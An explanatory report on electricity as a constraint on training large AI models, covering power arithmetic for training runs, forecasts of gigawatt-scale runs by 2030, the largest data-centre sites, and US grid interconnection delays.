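# Electric power as a constraint on training large AI models

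## Power, energy and the training of AI models

Developers train large AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, by running a single computation for weeks or months on specialised chips in a data centre. Running and cooling the chips now takes about as much electricity as a city uses. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing, puts the biggest site at about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware alone. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The site, at New Carlisle, belongs to Amazon and the AI developer Anthropic, and Epoch AI notes that a site of this kind may work on more than one model at a time. Forecasts of the power needed to train a single model in 2030 run as high as 16 gigawatts. Developers, utilities and governments therefore now describe power as the constraint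 on AI, though they do not all mean the same thing by it.

### What a training run is

A large AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. At first the weights are random, so the model's output is noise. Training software feeds the model a piece of data, measures how far its output was from the right one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the error smaller. It repeats this for billions or trillions of examples. A training run is the continuous computation that produces one model in this way.

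In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text and other data. This takes weeks or months and tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by a large group of outside experts. In reinforcement learning, which comes later, the model tries tasks such as solving mathematics problems or writing code, and the software adjusts the model's weights according to how well each attempt scores. The report also finds that since early 2025, gains in ability have come increasingly from these later stages and from extra computation when people use the model, and less from larger pretraining alone.

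Inference is running the finished model to produce answers or actions. The weights no longer change, and each request is a small, separate job.

Computation in AI is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) gives about 10²⁶ FLOP for training a recent leading model. If everyone on Earth did one such operation every second, they would need about 400 million years to finish. A chatbot's reply takes roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP, so one training run uses about as much computation as a trillion replies. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a review of data-centre power systems, cites a figure of 2.6 billion messages a day for ChatGPT alone by June 2025. At that rate, replies would use as much computation as the training run in about a year.

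Training a large AI model requires many chips running at once because a single chip would take far too long. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on the equivalent of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. At its peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, one H100 would have needed about 8,000 years. At the same speed, 100,000 of them would need about a month, though in practice they take longer because no training run keeps its chips at their peak.

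The chips also have to work in step. Developers usually spread copies of the model over groups of chips and give each group different data. Each group calculates changes to the weights, and the groups then exchange and combine their results so that every copy starts the next step with identical weights. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (Mohammadi, Wang et al., 2026) describes the dense traffic this exchange creates, in which every part of the cluster sends data to every other, and the special networks that carry it. Because a slow link leaves expensive chips idle, developers have packed the chips for one run close together, which also concentrates the demand for electricity. Inference does not require this, because users' questions are independent of each other and separate data centres can answer them.

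### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which something uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is power multiplied by time, measured in watt-hours. *Measuring electricity*, from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), gives the example of a 40-watt light bulb, which uses 200 watt-hours in five hours. A 200-watt appliance uses the same energy in one hour, but its supply must deliver five times as much power.

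A training run that draws 100 megawatts for 100 days uses 240 gigawatt-hours. With half the chips, the same computation would take 200 days and the same energy but only 50 megawatts. Finishing it in ten days would take one gigawatt. The number of operations and the efficiency of the chips largely determine the energy, and the developer sets the power by choosing how long the run lasts. However, developers have little room to make runs longer. Many already last more than 100 days, according to *Scaling Intelligence*, a forecast by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity sector. Methods improve so quickly that a developer who trains for a year risks finishing with an outdated model. So when developers complain about electricity, they nearly always mean power rather than energy. The energy bill is comparatively small. Epoch AI estimates in *Is almost everyone wrong about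 America's AI power problem?* (2025) that the chips in current leading data centres cost roughly ten times as much as the power.

The average US household uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, according to the EIA's *Energy use in homes*, or an average of 1.2 kilowatts. A modern rack of 72 AI chips, a cabinet a little over two metres tall, draws more than 100 kilowatts, so each chip with its share of the rack uses slightly more than a home. A megawatt (a million watts) would supply about 830 homes, and a gigawatt (a thousand megawatts) about 830,000. A gigawatt is also about the average draw of Seattle and a little under half of the Hoover Dam's generating capacity.

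Seattle's demand for electricity averages one gigawatt but peaks at about 1.7, and power companies need enough plants and lines to meet the peak.

### From the power plant to the chip

Power plants send out electricity at high voltage because delivering the same power then takes less current, so the wires lose less energy as heat. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) describes three parts of the delivery system in *Electricity Delivery and its Environmental Impacts*. Transmission lines carry electricity over long distances, transformers at substations lower the voltage, and distribution lines carry the electricity on to homes and businesses. Transformers can also raise voltage, and electricity passes through several of them on its way to a chip.

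An ordinary data centre of a few megawatts can connect to the distribution lines like any other business. Mohammadi and colleagues explain that one needing more than 100 megawatts should connect directly to the transmission network, which usually requires its own substation. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on sudden swings in the power draw of training runs, describes a typical layout in which electricity arrives at 13,800 volts. Transformers on the site lower the voltage, commonly to 480 volts. The electricity then passes through backup batteries, which bridge the gap until generators start if the grid fails, and through distribution units to the racks. The last converters lower it to about one volt. They sit close to the processors because a 100-kilowatt rack at one volt needs about 100,000 amperes, a current that is impractical to carry across a room. Less than half of the power a site draws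 reaches the AI chips. The rest goes to cooling, other computing equipment and losses along the way.

Grids store little electricity. The EPA explains that, for the most part, generators must produce it at the moment customers use it. A grid with a large surplus over the whole year may still have nothing to spare on the hottest afternoon in August.

Some developers put gas turbines next to the data centre, so the electricity travels only a short distance, at least at first. Even these sites almost always get a grid connection eventually, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology* for tracking data centres, so Epoch's analysts look for a substation in satellite photographs.

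### Three meanings of the constraint

"Power is the constraint" can mean that there is too little electricity in total (total supply), too little in one place (local supply), or too little soon enough (time to power). Each shortage can be temporary, ending once builders have had time to respond to demand that few of them had planned for, or lasting, still limiting training after years of effort and spending.

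Total supply is the power available across a whole country or grid. In one paper, Anthropic expected the US AI sector to need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, after two decades in which US electricity demand had grown by less than 1% a year. The burden of such a load varies by country. According to Epoch AI, 30 gigawatts is about 5% of average power generation in the United States, 2.5% in China, 25% in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in the United Kingdom.

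Epoch AI argues that US power supply stopped growing mainly because demand did. Its best evidence is that real electricity prices stayed roughly flat from 2000 to 2024, when they would be expected to rise if the country badly needed more power and could not build it. If that is right, the shortage should pass. But the price data end in 2024, just as AI demand was taking off. Wholesale prices in the mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before. Ostrovsky cites an independent monitor that attributes up to a quarter of the rise to data centres, while other observers blame the grid operator's forecasts.

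A lasting shortage would occur if turbines, fuel or public consent failed to keep up with demand no matter how much developers paid. This is bound to happen eventually if nothing else intervenes. AI uses a few per cent of US electricity today, and the power needs of data centres have been doubling roughly every year. Starting from 3%, five more doublings would reach about as much as the whole country now consumes. Unless demand slows for some other reason, most likely a lack of money, total supply will become the limit in the 2030s. A conclusion about whether power limits training in 2030 may therefore not hold for 2035.

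A country can have plenty of electricity and still be unable to deliver several gigawatts to a single site. The largest US power plant has a capacity of about 7 gigawatts, and Ostrovsky expects that training a leading model could take 10 by the end of the decade if trends continue. Only the largest training runs create this problem. Epoch AI estimates that AI's power use is split about equally between training, experiments and inference, and Ostrovsky reports that at three companies the final training run took less than a quarter of the computing budget for research and development. The largest run therefore uses a modest share of a company's electricity but strongly influences the size of its biggest site.

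Local power supply would be a lasting constraint on training only if the chips for one run had to stay together. If developers can spread a run over distant sites without losing much speed, or if they come to need smaller runs, the local constraint will end without new power plants. Neither change would increase the total power supply.

Time to power is the time from choosing a site to having electricity for its chips. A developer may have enough total power and a suitable site but still have to wait for lines, transformers and permission. Song and colleagues write that a data centre usually takes 18 to 36 months to build, while work on the grid takes 5 to 10 years. Epoch AI expects power to add only "months — but not years" to building times in the United States. The estimates are compatible because Song and colleagues describe the official route, while Epoch AI assumes developers will get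 around it.

Long waits for a grid connection are so damaging because the power drawn by the largest training runs has been growing about 2.2-fold a year. If that trend lasted five years, which is doubtful, a developer who applied today for a connection big enough for the largest current run, and got it after five years, would find the largest runs drawing some fifty times as much power. The delay would be temporary if it came from a single surge of applications that grid companies could work through, but it would last if every new generation of larger sites faced the same wait. At present, the sites are growing faster than grid procedures are changing.

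### Forecasts and policy

The computation used to train the largest models has been growing about fivefold a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites forecasts that this computation could grow 125-fold by 2030 without meeting hard limits in energy, chips or data. It also describes four scenarios for 2030 as plausible. In the one where progress slows, energy is among the bottlenecks.

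How a power constraint should change a forecast depends largely on whether the constraint is temporary or lasting. A temporary one delays progress, so that a model that would have appeared in January appears in July, and growth then continues as before. A lasting ceiling on power slows growth itself. If the power and length of a training run were both fixed, its computation could grow only as fast as chips became more energy-efficient, which for leading AI chips is about 40% a year. Over four years, computation would grow by a factor of about four, compared with more than 600 on the present trend. Better training methods would still achieve more with each operation, so models would keep improving, but most of the growth that people now extrapolate would be lost.

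The three meanings of a power constraint call for different policies. Building more power plants increases total supply but does little for a developer waiting for a transformer. Faster permits and grid connections shorten the time to power. Cheaper electricity hardly matters to a company that spends ten times as much on chips. Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang has made the common argument that China will win the AI race because it builds power plants faster. That argument is about total supply, so it is much weaker if American developers are mainly constrained by how soon they can get power, and weaker still while China is short of good chips.

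How far a government can use electricity to oversee AI depends partly on whether training has to happen in one place. A developer who needs several gigawatts at one site has to deal with whoever grants permits and grid connections there. If training can be spread over many smaller sites in several states or countries, no single authority has that much control over it, even if electricity is scarce overall.

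## How much power a training run needs

Five numbers determine the power a training run needs: how much computation it takes, how long it lasts, what share of the chips' peak speed it achieves, how much computation the hardware does per joule, and how much extra electricity the building uses. Developers rarely publish all five, but outsiders can estimate them roughly. The forecasts of several gigawatts for one run by 2030 come from applying the same arithmetic to growth rates.

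### The formula

Dividing a run's total FLOP by its length in seconds gives the average computing speed it needs. The chips' combined peak speed must be higher, because they spend much of a run waiting for data from memory or from one another. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) puts utilisation, the share of peak speed actually achieved, at 30–40% for most large runs. Dividing the average speed by the utilisation gives the peak speed required.

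Manufacturers publish both the peak speed of their hardware and the power it draws. A watt is one joule per second, so dividing FLOP per second by watts gives FLOP per joule, the hardware's energy efficiency at peak speed. Dividing the required peak speed by this efficiency gives the IT power, and multiplying by PUE adds cooling and electrical losses:

> average power = total FLOP × PUE ÷ (run time × utilisation × peak FLOP per joule of IT energy)

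Utilisation and efficiency must refer to the same number format. Chips' theoretical speed is about twice as high with 8-bit numbers as with more precise 16-bit ones, so mixing formats puts the result off by a factor of about two. Manufacturers rate hardware at roughly the most power it can draw for long periods, so a calculation from rated figures gives the capacity a site needs, which is higher than its average power. EPRI cites an estimate that AI servers draw about 70% of their rated power on average.

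According to EPRI, xAI trained Grok 3, which it released in February 2025, using about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP on at least 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Training took perhaps 120 days at a site with a peak capacity of around 150 megawatts. If xAI used 100,000 chips, they ran at an average of 39% of their peak speed in 16-bit format, which most developers were then using. This is at the top of the usual range, so the published figures are consistent with each other.

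### A ten-gigawatt example

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives the example of a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about a hundred times as much as Grok 4. To finish in a hundred days, or 8.64 million seconds, the run has to average 5.8 × 10²¹ FLOP per second. At 30% utilisation, it needs chips with a combined peak speed of about 2 × 10²² FLOP per second. When Epoch AI published the example in October 2025, it estimated that all the AI chips in the world had a combined peak speed of about half that.

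The example uses Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 chips with a peak speed of 3.6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second in 8-bit format and a rated power of 132 kilowatts. Epoch AI adds 10% for other computing equipment, which brings the IT power of a rack to 145 kilowatts and its efficiency to about 2.5 × 10¹² FLOP per joule. Dividing the required peak speed by this efficiency gives 7.8 gigawatts of IT power. With a PUE of 1.35, the whole facility needs 10.5 gigawatts.

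Epoch AI instead started with 10 gigawatts of power and calculated how much computation it would support. It found that this would power about 51,000 racks with a total of 3.7 million chips, which could do slightly less than 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days.

The power a training run needs depends heavily on utilisation, which ranges from 17% to 55% in Epoch AI's records of real runs. The same run would need about 18 gigawatts at 17% utilisation and less than 6 at 55%. A developer can therefore cut the power it needs by several gigawatts by raising utilisation, without better hardware.

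### Why developers do not simply take longer

Doubling the run time halves the power needed, so the run in the example would need about 5 gigawatts if it lasted 200 days and 2.6 if it lasted 400. Either run would use at most about 25 terawatt-hours. A developer short of power could extend the run from 100 days to 400 and need only a quarter as much power, but would wait ten more months for the model.

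So far, developers have not waited that long. EPRI reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days and Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model for about 90. The longest disclosed run for a recent large model is 180 days, for Falcon-180B. Runs have been getting longer by about 26% a year, and at that rate a typical run would go from 100 days to 400 in six years.

EPRI cites Sevilla and colleagues (2022), who found that if a training run lasts more than 14 or 15 months, a competitor who starts later with better chips and methods can finish on the same day with a better model.

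The limit on a run's length follows from a simplified argument. Suppose a developer has to fix its chips and methods when the run starts, and progress multiplies the useful computation that a given budget buys per day by e^g each year. For a run that lasts L years and ends on a fixed date, the total useful computation is proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g. A limit of 15 months corresponds to g = 0.8, or progress of about 2.2-fold a year. With fourfold progress a year, the longest sensible run would be under nine months.

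Competition pushes developers to keep training runs well short of any such limit. The leading companies release new models every few months, and spending a year training one model leaves fewer chips for other work. Still, run time is the one term in the formula that a developer can change at will. If power became scarce enough, longer runs would be an obvious response, and EPRI lists them as a possible workaround.

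### Where the watts go

Epoch AI has broken down the power a data centre draws at peak operation, mostly using the specifications of Nvidia's GB200 systems. For every 1,000 watts that the AI chips draw, the rest of the server, including its ordinary processors and the links between chips, draws another 530. Switches and management computers outside the servers add about 210 watts, and cooling, lighting and electrical losses add about 700. The total is about 2,440 watts, of which the AI chips draw about 41%.

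These overheads are slightly larger than those in the ten-gigawatt example and would raise its answer to 11.3 gigawatts. Overheads also vary between real sites. Epoch AI notes, for example, that air-cooled and water-cooled chillers can differ in efficiency by up to a factor of two.

Most of the 59% that does not reach the chips is hard to save. EPRI points out that PUE cannot fall below 1 and that Google already averages about 1.1, so perfect cooling and wiring would cut Google's power by only 9%. Removing all the overhead inside servers would at best halve the power, as two or three years of ordinary progress in chips would. Perfect utilisation, which no engineer expects to reach, would cut power by at most a factor of 2.5, and the computation in the largest runs grows by more than that factor every year. Over several years, only better chips and longer runs can offset much of the growth.

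### The forecast for 2030

Growth rates follow the same formula. If PUE and utilisation stay constant, then:

> growth in power = growth in computation ÷ (growth in run time × growth in energy efficiency)

In EPRI's historical example, each year computation grows 4-fold, runs get 26% longer and chips become 40% more efficient. Power should therefore grow by 4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4), or about 2.3-fold a year, which is close to the actual rate of 2.2-fold since 2018.

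The forecast assumes that, up to 2030, training computation keeps growing 4.2-fold a year (range 3.6 to 4.9), efficiency improves by 33–52% a year, and run times grow by only 10–20% a year, more slowly than before. The lower efficiency rate averages two historical trends for chips, and the higher one adds a doubling over five years as developers move from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. The analysts repeatedly drew random values from these three ranges and combined them. In the median result, the power needed for a training run grows 2.6-fold a year, and 80% of the results fell between 2.2 and 2.9.

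Small differences in the annual growth rate compound into large differences in power over five years. The trend line for the largest runs stood at about 80 megawatts at the start of 2025. By the start of 2030, it would reach 4 gigawatts if power grew 2.2-fold a year and 16 gigawatts if it grew 2.9-fold. The median rate gives about 9.5 gigawatts. The result also depends on the starting point. Grok 3, the largest run at the time, already used about 150 megawatts, and starting from there would give 8 to 31 gigawatts. The trend line is the safer choice because one unusually large run is weak evidence about the next five years, but 4 and 16 gigawatts are not firm limits.

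The weakest assumption is that the three rates are independent. EPRI's median is higher than the historical rate mainly because run times grow more slowly and the calculation assumes developers will compensate with bigger clusters, though they might accept slower growth in computation instead. Better chips might also lead developers to do more computation rather than use less power. EPRI acknowledges both problems and offers the historical rate of 2.2-fold a year as a more cautious forecast that does not depend on the three separate rates. A separate dataset of large AI computing clusters gives an even lower rate of 1.95-fold a year, which would mean a little over 2 gigawatts in 2030.

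The forecast also assumes that larger runs will remain worthwhile, even as developers shift from pretraining to reinforcement learning. EPRI argues mainly that training computation has grown at a similar rate since 2018 through several changes of method, and that reinforcement learning also improves with scale.

This forecast covers the power developers would want if the supply of electricity were unlimited. EPRI says it is unclear whether a 10-gigawatt training run will be feasible by 2030, even with the chips spread across several sites.

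Money is another limit that the calculation leaves out. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of an AI data centre at typically $30 billion per gigawatt of total power, most of it for chips and other computing hardware. Sixteen gigawatts would cost about $480 billion. The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, reports in *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* that five large technology companies together invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and were set to spend 75% more in 2026. One developer would need about two-thirds of what all five are spending in 2026. Using the site for many models over several years would make that cost easier to justify, but the upper end of the forecast still requires much richer AI companies than the lower end does. The largest companies can already afford four gigawatts, at about $120 billion.

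### The largest sites today

Developers do not announce how much power each training run uses, so the size of the sites they build is the best public evidence of whether the forecast is coming true. Epoch AI tracks the largest site by IT power.

| Date | Largest site | IT power (megawatts) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 237 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 |
| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon, New Carlisle | 398 |
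| December 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon, New Carlisle | 626 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic-Amazon, New Carlisle | 910 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 |
| October 2026 | Anthropic-Amazon, New Carlisle | 1,037 |

Epoch AI calculates that the record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is 2.3-fold a year, close to the growth in power for training runs. A line through the records up to June 2026 also gives a doubling every ten months. But from the first entry to the last, the record rose 4.4-fold in just over 26 months, which is a doubling every twelve months. Most of the difference comes from the months since March 2026, when the record grew by only 14%.

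Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity has doubled about every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Dividing this by the 2.3-fold annual growth in power implies that computation per watt has improved by about 43% a year, close to the 40% that Epoch AI finds for leading chips. The two series share some assumptions about chips, so their agreement is weak confirmation, but disagreement would be worrying.

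The next few records will probably come more slowly. The largest site now under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, according to Epoch AI. That would be a doubling in about 17 months. But Epoch AI lists a site only once construction has begun, so a company that breaks ground in 2027 and builds as fast as xAI has could still take the record in 2028.

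### Estimating a site's power from outside

Almost all the electricity that a data centre uses turns into heat, and AI data centres produce so much heat that most need large cooling equipment outdoors. Epoch AI's analysts buy satellite photographs, identify the type of cooling unit on the roof or beside the building, and count the units and their fans. They then estimate cooling capacity from the number and size of the fans, using a statistical model they built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Some of the heat comes from lights and power supplies, so they divide by a small overhead factor to get the IT power. To get the facility's total power, they multiply the IT power by about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, which run especially efficient sites, and by 1.4 for most others.

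A Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 megawatts of cooling.

Epoch AI's analysts can also use permits to estimate a site's power. US data centres normally need an air quality permit for their backup diesel generators, and the application lists the number of generators and the power each can supply. Companies often size these generators to carry the whole site, though less often at the largest sites. If a company discloses how many chips it has installed, the analysts can multiply that number by the server power per chip and add 14% for other computing equipment. Epoch AI trusts this method more than counting fans, but seldom has the data it requires. For OpenAI's Stargate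 site in Abilene, Texas, the analysts had six estimates of total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147.

Epoch AI expects about 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, that gives a range of about 740 to 1,450 megawatts. The estimates for the next two largest sites, Colossus 2 at 946 megawatts and Abilene at 824, are well within this range, so these figures can't establish which of the three is largest. Where the analysts could compare the cooling model with other evidence, its results were between 77% and 118% of the reference value. But they had adjusted the model to fit some of that evidence, so it may be less accurate for new sites.

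Misidentifying equipment can cause much larger errors. The analysts once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Fairwater for evaporative cooling towers, and their model gave 1.5 gigawatts for a building clearly too small to use that much power. Some older designs can lead to underestimates. Amazon's standard buildings, for example, have no obvious fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI estimates that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity in early December 2026, with a range of 30–79%. The database could be missing a site larger than New Carlisle, most likely outside the United States, although a gigawatt of cooling equipment is difficult to hide.

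### Why a site's capacity is not the power of one run

With Epoch AI's usual multiplier for Amazon, New Carlisle as a whole would need about 1,240 megawatts. A training run there could draw much less, because a run may not use all of a site's chips. For example, Anthropic, the coding company Cursor and the site's owner, SpaceXAI, all use Colossus 2. Even a developer with a site to itself may use some of the chips for experiments and inference.

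Buildings that Epoch AI counts as one data centre may not work as a single computer. It usually groups buildings less than about 10 kilometres apart if they share an owner or operator, whether or not a network links them. Companies also build larger sites than they need for their next model, so that they can do a very large run if they choose. EPRI reports that Amazon planned New Carlisle so that one run could use all of it, but might use it for other work if runs of that size prove unnecessary. Developers can also spread a run over several sites, as Google did with its Gemini models, so a run can draw more power than any one site has.

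This makes it hard to say whether EPRI's forecast is on track. Growth of 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year from 80 megawatts at the start of 2025 would put the largest run at about 340 to 560 megawatts in November 2026. A run that used between a quarter and a half of the New Carlisle site would fit the forecast, while one that used the whole site would be far ahead of it. Until a developer discloses more about a recent run, the size of the sites shows only that power on this scale is available.

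### How earlier forecasts have done

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a widely read essay series on the future of AI. He extrapolated the largest training cluster to about 1 gigawatt in 2026, 10 gigawatts in 2028 and 100 gigawatts in 2030, when it would use more than a fifth of US electricity. At the time, the largest site in Epoch AI's records had less than a quarter of a gigawatt. His forecast for 2026 was right, at least for the size of a site. He also expected the 2026 cluster to have the equivalent of about a million H100 chips, and Epoch AI projected about 1.1 million for Colossus 2 in July 2026. His 2028 figure looks much too high. It is about four times the planned size of Fairwater, so a developer would have to combine several of the largest sites in the world to reach it. Tenfold growth every two years is 3.2-fold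 a year, and no estimate of power growth since then has been that high.

Epoch AI made a more cautious forecast the same year in *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would likely be feasible by the end of the decade and would need more than 5 gigawatts. On the GB200 racks in the example above, a run of that size would need 42 gigawatts for 100 days. If chips improved by 33% a year for five years and the run lasted 200 days, it would need almost exactly 5 gigawatts. The forecast therefore depends on steady improvement in hardware, which has continued so far. To reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by mid-2030, training computation would have to grow a little over threefold a year from the level of Grok 4 in mid-2025, which is slower than the recent trend.

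In April 2025, Epoch AI expected the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 to need 9 gigawatts, as quoted in PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030*. If the power requirement doubled every year until 2030, the leading supercomputer would have needed about 560 megawatts in June 2026. Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts of IT power by June 2026, so sites have grown faster than this forecast implied.

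Short-range forecasts have been easier to get right, because analysts can watch the construction. In November 2025, Epoch AI expected the first gigawatt-scale AI data centre early in 2026. New Carlisle reached 910 megawatts of IT power in March, or about 1.1 gigawatts with cooling, but its IT power alone didn't pass a gigawatt until October. Company plans have also been fairly accurate. EPRI's list from August 2025 had Abilene reaching 1.2 gigawatts in 2026, and that November it had about 1.15, based on Epoch AI's estimate and its usual multiplier. The list also includes Anthropic's prediction that the largest runs would need 5 gigawatts by 2027, spread over several sites. That now looks early, since the largest single site should have only about 1.5 gigawatts of IT power for most of that year.

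### World and US totals

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would have needed about 30 gigawatts of power. It multiplied the number of each type of chip by its rated power, then by 2.5 to account for servers, cooling and other overheads. The actual draw was lower, because the estimate assumes every chip is running at its rated power and includes chips not yet installed in a data centre.

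The estimate of 30 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide is three times the 10 gigawatts EPRI had assumed in August 2025, a few months earlier. AI power had been growing by 60–70% a year, so growth explains only part of the difference, and EPRI's figure was probably too low. EPRI had also assumed that half of the capacity was in the United States. If that share is right, the country already had about 15 of the 30 gigawatts, whereas Epoch AI still put US capacity at about 5 gigawatts in November 2025 and expected 20 to 30 by late 2027. The US share may be higher than half, since EPRI cites a dataset of publicly known AI supercomputers in which the United States has 75% of the computing performance.

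EPRI started from 10 gigawatts and projected more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030 and more than 50 in the United States, or about 4% of US generating capacity. The US projection ranges from 30 gigawatts if technology companies' investment grows by only 5% a year to 70 gigawatts if chip production grows by 70%. Growth of 60–70% a year from 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025 would take the world total past 100 gigawatts in 2028.

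The IEA mostly counts energy, and its figures cover data centres of every kind. EPRI cites 415 terawatt-hours for 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts, of which AI used about 15%. The IEA found that data centres' electricity use rose by 17% in 2025, with AI data centres growing faster than the rest, while the world's electricity demand rose by 3%. The IEA's satellite tracking, reported in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, shows that the capacity of data centres built specifically for AI more than tripled in 18 months. That is about 2.1-fold a year, slightly slower than the growth Epoch AI records for the largest site.

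In November 2026 the IEA warned that data centres' energy demand could double by 2030 (Euronews, *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns*, 2026). In 2025 it also forecast a doubling by 2030, with demand from AI data centres growing fourfold. EPRI converts that forecast to about 60 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide. Chips sold by the end of 2025 already needed half of that. Unless chip sales slow sharply, or many chips sit idle for lack of power, AI capacity will pass 60 gigawatts well before 2030.

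## Connecting a large site to the electricity grid

A developer who wants a gigawatt from the grid has to apply to a utility and then usually wait for new equipment and power lines. *Interconnection Processes for Large Loads* (Thomas and Matevosyan, 2026), a report for an association of power engineers, gives timelines of up to 11 years for power lines and power plants. Planning and permits take more of that time than construction does.

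### One request for a gigawatt

US utilities with a formal process for connecting large sites follow seven phases. Before applying, the developer looks for a place on the network with spare capacity. The application describes the site's equipment and power demand, and many utilities now also ask for a deposit and proof that the developer controls the land.

After a quick screening, engineers carry out a system impact study. They add the site's gigawatt of demand to a computer model of the grid at peak load and look for lines and transformers that would overload. They also simulate how much current would flow in a short circuit and whether the grid would return to stable operation after a disturbance. If they find a problem, they work out which parts of the network to upgrade and what that would cost. In a facility study, engineers then design the physical connection and estimate its cost.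 If the developer accepts, it signs an agreement with the utility, which builds, tests and energises the connection.

The process for connecting a large site varies widely. Kahrl and Frick (2026), in *Speed to Power*, found only three US grid operators with a specific process for large loads. The Texas process applies to loads of 75 megawatts or more, while Portland General Electric's starts at 1 megawatt.

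The best figures on how long the studies take come from power plants, which wait in a separate but similar queue. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), a magazine essay, gives a median of 34 months from request to signed agreement, for agreements signed in 2023. Each study depends on the ones before it, because engineers assume that upgrades planned for earlier applicants will go ahead. But developers have withdrawn 72% of requests made since 2000, and each withdrawal can force engineers to redo later studies. One 242-megawatt wind farm was already running when a restudy raised its share of the upgrade costs from $33.5 million to $99 million. Many grid operators now study requests in groups so that a single withdrawal has less effect.

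The upgrades can take longer than the studies. A new line needs land and permits along its whole length, and a very large site may need more than one. Bashir, Sherwood and colleagues argue in *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) that multi-gigawatt training sites require upgrades across much of the surrounding network, as well as on the path from the power plant. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, developers faced waits of up to seven years in 2025, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS.

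A gigawatt site also needs several large transformers. Manufacturers build these to order in a few factories, and demand has grown faster than the factories' capacity. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a power transformer in the second quarter of 2025 at 128 weeks, or about two and a half years. Kahrl and Frick suggest that utilities could buy equipment before they have a customer for it, and that developers could be allowed to build the connection themselves.

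If a request took 34 months to reach an agreement and the utility then waited 128 weeks for a transformer, the site would get power a little over five years after the request. Power plants completed in the United States in 2025 took a similar time, a median of five years from request to operation, according to *AI wants electricity now. The electric grid needs years to catch up* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

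A site may also get its grid power in stages. xAI's site in Memphis could reportedly draw only 8 megawatts from the grid when it opened in 2024, so the company ran it mostly on gas turbines.

### Duplicate requests and late projects

By August 2026, requests to connect large loads in Texas totaled an estimated 474 gigawatts (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That is five and a half times the record demand on the grid run by ERCOT, which supplies about 90% of the state's electricity. In June 2025 the total was about 108 gigawatts, which Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey (2025) already considered unrealistic in *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale*.

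Most of the data centres in the Texas connection queue will never be built. Thomas and Matevosyan cite a February 2026 count of about 650 planned data-centre projects in the whole United States, with a combined demand of 176 gigawatts. A month later, the Texas queue alone included data centres requesting about 360 gigawatts, roughly twice as much.

Developers often apply for grid connections in several places for one data centre because they can't tell in advance which will be quickest or cheapest. Each extra application takes up engineers' time, which lengthens the wait and gives developers more reason to file several. Duplicate applications also inflate the forecasts that utilities use to decide what to build.

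Perhaps half of the real projects will also be late. Kathryn Burke of the insurance firm Marsh told Osmonbekov that she expected 50–60% of US data-centre projects to miss the one-to-two-year timetable companies hope for. This is one insurer's forecast for projects in general, so it doesn't show how many sites due in 2026 have missed their dates. It also measures delay against the timetable developers want, which may be much shorter than any utility promised. The largest AI sites seem to have done better, since Abilene and New Carlisle have stayed close to what forecasters expected.

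### Spare energy and scarce peaks

Demand on the ERCOT grid peaks at about 85.5 gigawatts but averages 54.4, according to figures that Bashir and colleagues compiled. In PJM, the largest US grid, which stretches from Chicago to New Jersey and North Carolina, demand peaks at 160.6 gigawatts and averages 94.5. Much of the equipment needed for the peak is therefore unused in an ordinary hour, and over a year it could supply a new data centre with plenty of energy.

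A utility that grants an ordinary, or firm, connection promises power in every hour, including the peak. Utilities can promise this to homes fairly cheaply because households rarely all use their full power at once. Bashir and colleagues report that on residential lines, the sum of individual peaks is typically 1.4 to 3 times the combined peak. The utility gets no such saving from a training site that runs close to full power day and night, because a gigawatt of new training load adds about a gigawatt to the peak.

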